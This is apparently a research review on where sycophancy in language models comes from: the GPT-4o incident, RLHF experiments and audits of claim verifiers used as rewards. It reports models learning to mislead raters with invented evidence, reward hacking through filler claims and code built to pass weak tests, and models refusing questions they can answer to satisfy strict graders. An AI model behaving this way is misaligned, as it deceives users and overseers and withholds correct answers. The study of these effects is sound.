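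OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

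Tests before the launch did not catch the problem. The usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions.

The incident is better evidence for an effect of reward than a survey of finished models would be, because pretraining alone can't easily explain why behaviour changed so much between two versions of an assistant. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no run in which only that signal changed. OpenAI also thought memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

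The account also supports the view that reward can restrain sycophancy as well as encourage it. If OpenAI is right, its primary reward signal was restraining sycophancy before the update.

### Persuading raters who can't check

An answer can win approval without matching what a user or rater already believed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs.

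For the stories, they used two reward models, one fitted to judgments of such arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

People then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved. They accepted 41% of wrong story answers before training and 65% after it with the first reward model, and 47% before and 70% after with the second. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model had learned to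 write code that passed the evaluators' tests but was harder to read.

Later work casts serious doubt on the story result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories and the policy saw only a short opening section. In about 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o classified this section as lacking the information needed to answer. In those cases the policy could still learn to sound convincing, but not to answer correctly. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full story either, but those judges had other aids.

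When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model but truncated the stories as before, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only the setting with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the programming setup had cut off about a third of the prompts.

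The story experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but together with the corrected version, it is better evidence about evaluators that lack the facts. A reward model that couldn't see the story rewarded plausible arguments, while training led to correct answers when both the reward model and the model being trained could see it. This supports giving a verifier documents, at least when they contain the answer.

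### The stage at which sycophancy appears

If raters' preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, it should appear or grow sharply when training on those preferences begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three families of small open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example responses. The preference stage then trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, here by direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a related method that needs no separate reward model.

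They used three existing tests:

- In the rebuttal test, a model answers a maths or medical question and then faces increasingly forceful objections, the last of which cites a source. The score is the rate at which it moves from a correct answer to a wrong one.
- In the opinion test, a user describes his or her views and asks the model to choose between two positions. A score of 50% means that the model agrees and disagrees equally often.
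- In the social test, the model gives personal advice. The score averages how often it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

The scores are percentages, and higher ones mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
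| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Every model's score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after the preference stage. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came when OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally means rewards from automatic checks instead of raters. The comparison doesn't identify the cause of that increase, and Tülu 3's score rose by only 1.5 points at the same stage.

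Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Preferred responses activated it more than rejected ones in all three families, as the rater account predicts. But SFT data activated it about as strongly on average as preference data, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The measure may partly track a pleasant tone, since the highest-scoring datasets contained many words such as "glad" and "fun".

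Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they count changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how firmly the model held it and how hard a claim pushes the model toward a different one. They measure firmness as the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one, and the push as the amount by which the claim reduces that log ratio.

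Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested answer 5%, so its firmness is about 2.9. Another model gives them 60% and 30%, so its firmness is about 0.7. A claim with a push of 2 moves both models equally but changes only the second model's answer.

Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. Base models already moved toward a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. For ten comparisons between sources or wordings, the direction was the same in a base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so much of the effect may not be deference.

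Giving up an answer in conversation had a different origin. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be measured mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. The behaviour was present after SFT. In the Tülu 3 lineage it was worst at that stage and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

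When the user instead suggested a specific wrong answer in the second turn, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Most of these models were only slightly less likely to switch when their original answer was firm. The exception was Qwen2.5 Instruct, which switched on nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

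In both studies, the effect of preference training depended on the recipe. On Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, it also made Tülu 3 less sycophantic and OLMo 3 slightly more so. Base models, however, often gave up correct answers on the rebuttal test but not in Yao and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals included arguments and citations, and a language model graded the free-form replies, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and measured the probabilities of the answer letters. Base models are not trained in conversation, so their results probably depend heavily on how they are tested.

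### How much rater pressure can explain

No study gives a single figure for the share of sycophancy that comes from raters, but Yang and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate for their models. On the opinion test, each family's score rose by 20 to 22 points between the base model and the final one. The preference stage contributed none of that rise in SmolLM3, about 10% in OLMo 3 and about a third in Tülu 3. On the social test, the preference stage contributed about 12% of the rise in OLMo 3 and none in the other two. On the rebuttal test, the final scores were lower than the base scores, so there was no overall rise to attribute.

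These shares could understate the influence of raters. Much of the SFT data in these recipes came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so a small model may imitate habits that raters rewarded in those larger models. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence. The three families also learned from fixed sets of pairs. Optimising against live user ratings may produce a much larger effect, as it seems to have done at OpenAI.

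Pretraining offers a different explanation for the base models' behaviour. A model that predicts text learns that early statements in a document are evidence about what comes later, and that an expert's statement is better evidence than a stranger's. A person who describes strong political views and then answers a political question will usually answer in line with those views. A base model can therefore favour the user's opinion, as all three did in about 72% of cases, before any evaluator has scored its answers. This explanation fits agreement with a claim in the prompt better than it fits giving way to a bare objection, which the base models in Yao and colleagues' experiment mostly didn't do.

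Imitation during SFT could explain much of the rest. If the example responses apologise and reconsider whenever a user objects, a model can learn to do the same without being rewarded for it. Reward from raters can then strengthen the habit, weaken it or leave it unchanged, and each of these happened in at least one of the models tested.

A policy trained with a claim verifier normally starts from a model that has gone through pretraining and often SFT. If the policy defers to users after training with the verifier, it may already have done so before. Showing that a verifier causes conformity therefore requires comparing the same model before and after this training, or comparing two runs that differ only in the verifier's verdicts.

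## Audits of claim verifiers and of the factuality training built on them

A model can conform to a verifier's mistakes only if the verifier repeats them often enough for training to reinforce them. Recent audits suggest that verifiers do repeat them, and that they reject true claims much more often than they accept false ones.

### Which claims verifiers get wrong

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* tested two smaller judges besides Gemini, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Each judged about 3,300 claims. Some claims were about invented people, whom no judge could know anything about. Others gave a real subject a wrong value, which the experimenters treated either as a lie or as newly true because of a recent change. Some of the true claims came with a source sentence, and the experimenters told the judge in the prompt that any such source was correct.

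| Claim | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| Truth about an invented person, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| Truth about an invented person, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Changed fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Changed fact, no source | 4% | 1% |

The weaker judge accepted false claims no more often than the stronger one, but it rejected a third of the true claims that had a source. The prompt explains some of this strictness. It instructed the judges to be strict fact-checkers and to answer only "True" or "False", so they had to pick one even without evidence, and in those cases both answered "False" every time.

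A language model that graded legal answers also erred on the side of strictness. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers re-graded answers by GPT-4o that the model had already graded. The model had rejected 15% of the answers they considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered wrong. It could reject an answer that fit the facts but lacked detail, even when a person would have accepted it.

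### Retrieval, reading and memory

A verifier can reject a true claim because its search finds no evidence, because it misreads the evidence, or because its language model learned something different in training. Each kind of error needs a different fix, and a policy trained on the verifier's judgments would learn something different from each.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured the effect of retrieval by changing only the documents they checked claims against. They used VeriScore, a claim verifier that searches the web and treats a true claim without evidence the same as a false one. When they checked claims from biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported also had support on the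 web.

To find cases where VeriScore misread the evidence, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims using that evidence alone. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without factuality training made about 28 claims per biography, of which VeriScore rejected about 16. If the audit's rates held there, the evidence would have supported five or six of those 16. This estimate is rough because the sample did not represent all claims equally. The audit also can't detect false claims that VeriScore accepted because a web page was wrong, since the annotators took the evidence as given.

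*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* shows that a judge's verdict can depend on its memory even when a document is present. Under the same prompt, phi4 accepted 99% of sourced claims about unfamiliar people and 30% of sourced claims that contradicted its memory. Llama 3.2's acceptance fell from 65% to 40%. The contradicting claims were fictional, however, and a judge is often right to doubt a single sentence that overturns a well-known fact. The result therefore doesn't show how often verifiers reject real news.

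*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) ran the opposite test by removing the source document. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported, judges with the document had a balanced accuracy of 78–80%, where guessing would give 50%. Without it, they scored only 57–59%, and more capable judges did no better. This comparison slightly disadvantages judges working from memory, because the labels record whether the document supports a claim, and an unsupported claim can still be true. But judges without the document also marked 73–80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong, and judges with it still marked 25–57%.

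Retrieval gaps would train a policy to avoid poorly documented subjects. Reading errors would act more like random noise, unless they depend on something the policy controls, such as phrasing. Errors of memory most closely resemble a rater's opinion, since they favour the answer that the verifier's language model would give on its own.

### Mistakes that models share

A second model may not catch the first one's mistakes. Of the 424 lies about known facts in the judge audit, phi4 accepted 25 and Llama 3.2 accepted 17, but those 42 acceptances involved only 28 distinct lies. If the two judges had erred independently, they would have shared about one lie on average. Some repeats may come from a lie that appeared in more than one run, but the researchers attribute them to both judges having seen the same claims. A few lies may sound plausible to any model trained on similar text.

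The model in training may share these mistakes too. Before training, the experimenters measured how strongly the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, favoured its own answer over each claim. A simple threshold on this measure flagged 77% of the lies about known facts, but on average only 65% of the subset of these lies that a judge had accepted. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* calls this evidence exploratory, since it rests on ten combinations of judge and run. If the pattern is real, it matters for the argument about reward, because training most easily reinforces false answers that a model already gives some of the time.

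### Two rewards for long answers

The methods that train on verifiers handle these errors differently. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give an answer with T claims, of which the verifier accepts F, the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · w

The first term is the precision measure from the lighthouse example. The others are the bonuses for detail and for being preferred, with weights λ and μ. The value of w is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.

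An answer in the wrong format earns −1 instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions.

| Training | Claims accepted | Accepted claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
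| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model uses precision and preference, without the bonus for detail. The run with the highest share of accepted claims produced the least helpful answers, because the model added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. A policy can therefore raise its score from a verifier a good deal by choosing claims that are easy to verify.

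*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary reward. The reward is 1 if a language model, Qwen3-32B, finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also gets a 1.

The two rewards treat missing evidence in opposite ways. If a search found nothing about when the lighthouse received electric light, VeriScore would reject both 1954 and 1961, and the policy would learn to leave the year out. The binary reward would accept either year, so training would not push the policy to change its answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding training questions with fewer than three retrieved documents.

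With the binary reward, the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over two tests. A VeriScore reward lowered it to 40.6%, while a general quality score from a language model raised it to 65.4%. The binary reward worked mainly by making the model say less. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The training was also sensitive to the penalty for drifting from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

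Another group's reruns were less encouraging. *Only Say What You Know* trained several models with both rewards and scored them with VeriScore's F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

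The choice of metric can't fully explain why Qwen3-8B no longer improved. If a model drops false claims and keeps its correct ones, its F1 should rise too. The training data and the starting models' behavior may explain more, but neither study isolates their effects.

### Rerunning five methods

Amatya and colleagues reran five published methods for making models more factual. They followed each method's own setup as closely as possible but did not fully reproduce any of the published results.

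- FLAME trains a model on its own answers and then teaches it to prefer those with a larger share of supported claims. The factuality gain returned in the rerun. The claim that it cost no helpfulness did not, as the model won 37.7% of comparisons with a conventionally trained version, against a published 51.2%.
- FactAlign marks whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. The released model scored 2.7 points above its starting point, but a smaller model that the researchers retrained without part of the data lost 2.6 points.
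- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error, along with rewards for format and factual reasoning. The released model's accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this figure leaves out refusals. Refusals had risen from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers out of 500 had fallen from nine to two.
- FactGRPO is their name for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21 in the original.
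- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, puts the estimate in the prompt and adjusts the reward to match. The average gain was 0.3 points, against 1.2 for the comparable published version.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all five and ran the same tests on the resulting models. TruthfulQA asks short questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. VeriScore checked the biographies, with and without a filter that removed irrelevant claims.

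| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it answers a request for a biography in about three words. Its precision on relevant claims is significantly higher than the untrained model's, but Amatya and colleagues treat this as an artefact of the short answers. The only other statistically significant improvement was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in F1 on biographies after the relevance filter.

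Amatya and colleagues attribute much of this to the rewards, which they find give credit for length, format or brevity. FAITH's reward model accepts a reply that appears within the reference answer, and its first training stage uses very short answers. That stage alone cut biographies from 274 words to 3. On open-ended questions, KnowRL's model never produces the tags needed for its format reward, and its factual check finds no matching pages. This leaves only a verdict on the whole answer, and the answers grow longer and less precise. When the researchers scored every model's answers with every method's reward, FLAME's reward was higher for the untrained model than for FLAME itself. FactGRPO's reward was higher for its own model only because the other models' answers failed its format check.

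They also counted filler claims, which are true but don't address the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model produced a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factual precision, where the maximum is just under 1, and 0 for relevance. About two fifths of the long answers from each method contained filler, except for FAITH, whose replies were very short.

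FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims, so filler is a possible form of reward hacking. But the rerun doesn't show that the reward caused the filler, because about 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained it, which is at the low end of the range across methods. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' own comparison of weights is better evidence, because irrelevant statements became more of a problem when they added the bonus for detail.

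The rerun has other limits. The researchers gave the FactGRPO model about a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added weights, and its average reward hardly rose. The model already did poorly on TruthfulQA after the supervised stage, before training with the verifier's reward began. The researchers also trained each method only once and had to replace some components that the original teams had not released. Their results cast doubt on how easily the published gains transfer to a new setup, but they don't show that full-scale training with a verifier fails.

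### Two models with the same score

Even a large, reproducible gain in a verifier's score would not show whether the model had become more truthful. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 60 of them true. The verifier accepts 45 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones. After training, the model leaves out 15 of the claims that the verifier rejected.

| Model | Total claims | Accepted | Verifier's score | Actually true |
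|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 50 | 50% | 60% |
| Drops 15 false claims | 85 | 50 | 59% | 71% |
| Drops 15 true claims | 85 | 50 | 59% | 53% |

The verifier's score rises equally in both cases, but in the second the model has become less accurate by conforming to the verifier's wrong rejections. A second verifier can distinguish the two models only if it accepts some of the true claims that the first one rejects. If it uses the same search engine or a language model that has memorized similar facts, it may reject the same true claims and give both models 59% again. Using more questions or repeating the measurement wouldn't reveal the difference.

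The published evaluations differ in how closely their tests resemble the training verifier:

- Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with Llama-3.3-70B and tested with the original VeriScore, which uses other fine-tuned models. But both versions follow the same procedure with Google Search, and the test verifier also derives from a Llama model. The researchers had no human check of the results and warn that training may have favoured the "quirks" of their verification system.
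- *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* trains its truthfulness reward model on verdicts reached with Wikipedia passages. One of its tests, FActScore, also relies on Wikipedia.
- Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B and tested long answers with models from the GPT-4.1 family, which are less closely related. They also used short questions with answer keys.

The answer keys provide the most independent evidence. After training, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most of the improvement came from abstaining, which the trained model did on 55% of PopQA questions and 28% of GPQA questions. When the model had to answer, its accuracy barely changed, rising from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

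These results count against widespread conformity to false beliefs, which should have lowered accuracy when the model had to answer. They can't rule out conformity on a few topics. If the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of the model's correct PopQA answers, and the model stopped giving any of them, its accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. Forcing the model to answer also wouldn't reveal a policy that had learned to omit facts it could still recall.

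Amatya and colleagues' human audit is independent in another way, since it measures the verifier's mistakes directly, but it doesn't test whether the trained models learned them. TruthfulQA comes closest to testing subjects where a verifier might be wrong, because web pages repeat many common misconceptions. But the study doesn't report which of those questions the training verifiers got wrong, so a loss of accuracy on them can't be traced to the verifiers' verdicts.

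The two reward studies and the rerun did not select questions based on the training verifier's errors. A direct test would start with facts that the model states correctly but the verifier rejects, then compare the model's answers after training with those of a model trained on corrected verdicts.

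## Controlled experiments on what a model takes from an automated judge

Yue and Vance ran a test of this kind on short trivia answers. In some of their 814 training runs, the graders differed only in their verdicts on a dozen correct answers. These runs produced the refusal to name capitals of former states. Many of the other runs tested what else a model might take from its grader, and the models took surprisingly little.

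### How the trivia runs worked

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO for 120 steps per run. Each run trained on 750 questions from one of three public question sets and was tested on about 750 others. Saying "I don't know" received half the reward of an accepted answer, so answering had a higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept. A KL penalty kept the models close to their starting point.

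The main graders were:

- an answer key, which compares the reply with a list of reference answers
- five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which see the question and the reply but no reference answer
- two better-informed judges, one of them Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other an open judge with the reference answer in its prompt
- artificial graders whose mistakes the experimenters placed by hand

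Other runs used a panel of five judges or the model's own most common answer as the grader.

An open judge returns a probability that a reply is correct and accepts the reply if that probability exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the judges accepted many wrong answers, and models trained with most of these judges learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds until each judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. In some runs, they set the threshold so that a judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

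Making the judge stricter also made it reject more right answers. At the 35% setting, the judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted only 2% of Llama's wrong answers on one question set but rejected 56% of its right ones. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but still rejected the answer because the threshold was about 98%.

### Verdicts on single answers

When a lenient judge rewards some false answers, the model learns them, but mostly for the questions it was trained on. On those questions, the judge that trained a model accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, about 9% as large.

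The result was cleaner with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash function that assigns each question-answer pair an effectively random number. After the model was trained, this grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers on training questions and 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

These runs also support the theory that training reinforces false answers a model already gives some of the time. When the untrained model gave a wrong answer in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts, that answer became the model's final answer in 21–26% of cases if the hash grader rewarded it, compared with 0.5% if it did not. The learning depended on repeating the same question, and further training without repeats added almost nothing. A model could therefore learn to date one lighthouse's electric light to 1961 without learning any other error in the guidebook.

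A grader's correct verdicts also had little effect beyond the questions they were given on. For comparison, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and had it abstain where those answers agreed least, as often as the trained model abstained. On a 100-point version of the reward, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Models trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 0.3 points above it, and models trained with the judge that had the reference answers scored 1.0 above, but neither difference was clearly more than zero. The graders' knowledge accounted for about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

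This is evidence against the strongest version of the shared-cause claim, in which the policy learns to infer what its evaluator believes and say it. Such a policy should have gained more from a more knowledgeable grader. But the evidence is limited because a small model can't report facts it never learned, so it could be disposed to say what its evaluator believes and still lack the knowledge to do it.

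How much of the effect carried over to new questions depended on whether the model could detect the pattern in the question or in its own answer. The table gives the effect on new questions as a share of the effect on training questions.

| Pattern in the grader's verdicts | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges tend to reject | 9% |
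| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Rejects right answers, as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects right answers on certain types of question | 77–87% |

For the last row, the experimenters rejected 80% of the right answers to eight types of question they had chosen. When they instead targeted a random half of the questions within every type, so that the wording didn't show which questions were targeted, about 4% carried over.

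The 26% for mistakes that all the judges share is a reason to worry about false beliefs common to many models. The form of the answer and the kind of question explained half to two thirds of that shared part. A direct test found no clear difference between how much wrong rejections and wrong acceptances spread, although Yue and Vance had expected wrong rejections to spread more because they were more predictable.

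### Twelve verdicts about former states

To measure how far models stop answering a whole kind of question, Yue and Vance wrote a list of 270 former states and 65 present-day countries, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and Qwen could name 149. At the 35% setting, four judges accepted 13–45% of the models' right answers about former states and 54–92% of those about present-day countries. Llama's refusals differed more sharply between the two groups than the judges' verdicts did. It refused to name 89–98% of the former-state capitals it could name before training and 1–6% of the present-day ones. Qwen refused to name 53–82% of the former-state capitals.

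Strict grading alone would make a model abstain more, so the researchers compared these models with controls trained on an answer key that also rejected right answers at random. At the same overall abstention rate, the controls abstained on 50% of the former-state capitals with Llama and 19% with Qwen. The judges' choice of which answers to reject therefore had a large effect beyond that of strict grading.

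In a further experiment, the researchers isolated the cause by saving one judge's rejections as a fixed list and editing only the verdicts on the twelve former-state capitals that the model answered correctly in training.

| Rejected, out of twelve | Known capitals Llama refused | Known capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

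Each figure is the average of two runs, which sometimes differed widely. When none of the twelve answers were rejected, Llama refused 9% of the questions about capitals in one run and 54% in the other. The contrast was sharper with a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Over three runs each, Llama refused an average of 5% when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Both groups abstained on only 6–8% of ordinary test questions, so a developer watching the overall abstention rate would not have noticed the difference.

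The effect also appeared beyond former states, on questions asking which country a place is in, where the judges had also rejected many right answers. On new questions of this kind that Llama had reliably answered correctly, the models trained with the judges refused 83%, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%.

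Such blind spots appear only when the grader is strict. Yue and Vance found none when the threshold forced a judge to reject less than 5% of correct answers, and every clear case came from a threshold that forced it to reject at least 22%. Factuality rewards can be about as strict. By the rates in Amatya and colleagues' human audit, VeriScore rejected roughly a third of the claims that its own evidence supported. The audit doesn't show whether those rejections cluster on particular kinds of fact, which the trivia runs suggest matters more than how many there are.

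The models retained most of the knowledge they withheld. When "I don't know" was blocked, the Llama models trained by the four strict judges gave the right capital in 95% of the cases they had refused, and the Qwen models did so in 90%.

That result partly depends on the KL penalty. Without it, accuracy fell from 75% to 39% in two Llama runs with a lenient judge. Even with the penalty, four Qwen runs trained with an answer key that wrongly rejected many valid answers of all kinds came to answer "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, these models were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training.

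### Is it sycophancy to withhold an answer?

Abstaining to satisfy an evaluator is arguably a form of sycophancy. A model that says "I don't know" about a capital it can name misrepresents its knowledge because an evaluator rewarded abstention over the truth. As with flattery, the user loses a correct answer for the sake of the evaluator's approval. The classification of sycophancy by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also includes silence about a concern that the user needed to hear.

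But the model does not appear to have adopted the judge's own assessment. The judge rated "Rome" almost certainly right, and the experimenters' strict threshold turned that rating into a rejection. A model echoing the judge would therefore have answered "Rome". The judge's rejections also differed from its own answers on another question set. When the researchers asked it to answer those questions itself, it gave the right answer in 67–81% of the cases where it had rejected a right answer under the strict threshold.

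Llama's refusals also did not match the judge's verdicts closely. Llama refused 62–95% of the questions about capitals of former states where its judge would have accepted the answer, and it answered most of the questions about present-day capitals where the judge would have rejected the answer. For instance, the judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day countries. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. With a more lenient threshold, the same judge rejected 44% of the former-state answers, and Llama refused only 7% of the former-state questions. Llama's refusals seem to exaggerate large differences between the judge's rejection rates for the two groups and not reflect small ones.

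The objections seem stronger. The model learned an inaccurate rule about when to keep quiet, which fits the definition of inherited conformity but has little to do with pleasing anybody. No user stated an opinion in these runs, and the model didn't go on to assert the judge's falsehoods about new subjects.

Still, the model could always earn reward by not answering, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if it had to answer and the judge consistently accepted the same false pattern across a whole subject. Open-ended writing also remains untested. Yue and Vance tried a second task in which judges scored answers to harmless requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on any category, so the task could not test the effect. Blind spots spread more weakly in three smaller models.

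### Rubrics that reward agreement with users

An automatic grader can produce ordinary sycophancy toward users if its instructions favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by changing only the rubric, the written criteria an LLM judge applies.

The researchers started with 3,602 values, such as empathy and thoroughness, from a catalogue of values observed in real conversations with AI. A language model screened these for values that might lead a judge to prefer sycophantic answers, and they selected 20. Another model, Claude Opus, then wrote the rubrics from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy.

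Some rubrics nevertheless came close to requiring sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that prioritised the opposite, such as honest criticism instead of support.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 GRPO steps, and once more with a neutral judge. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored every answer from 1 to 5. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the reward did not use the human votes in those datasets. A separate grader then measured how often each trained model agreed inappropriately on 3,328 test messages.

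| Rubrics used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasise the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasise its opposite | 36.93% |

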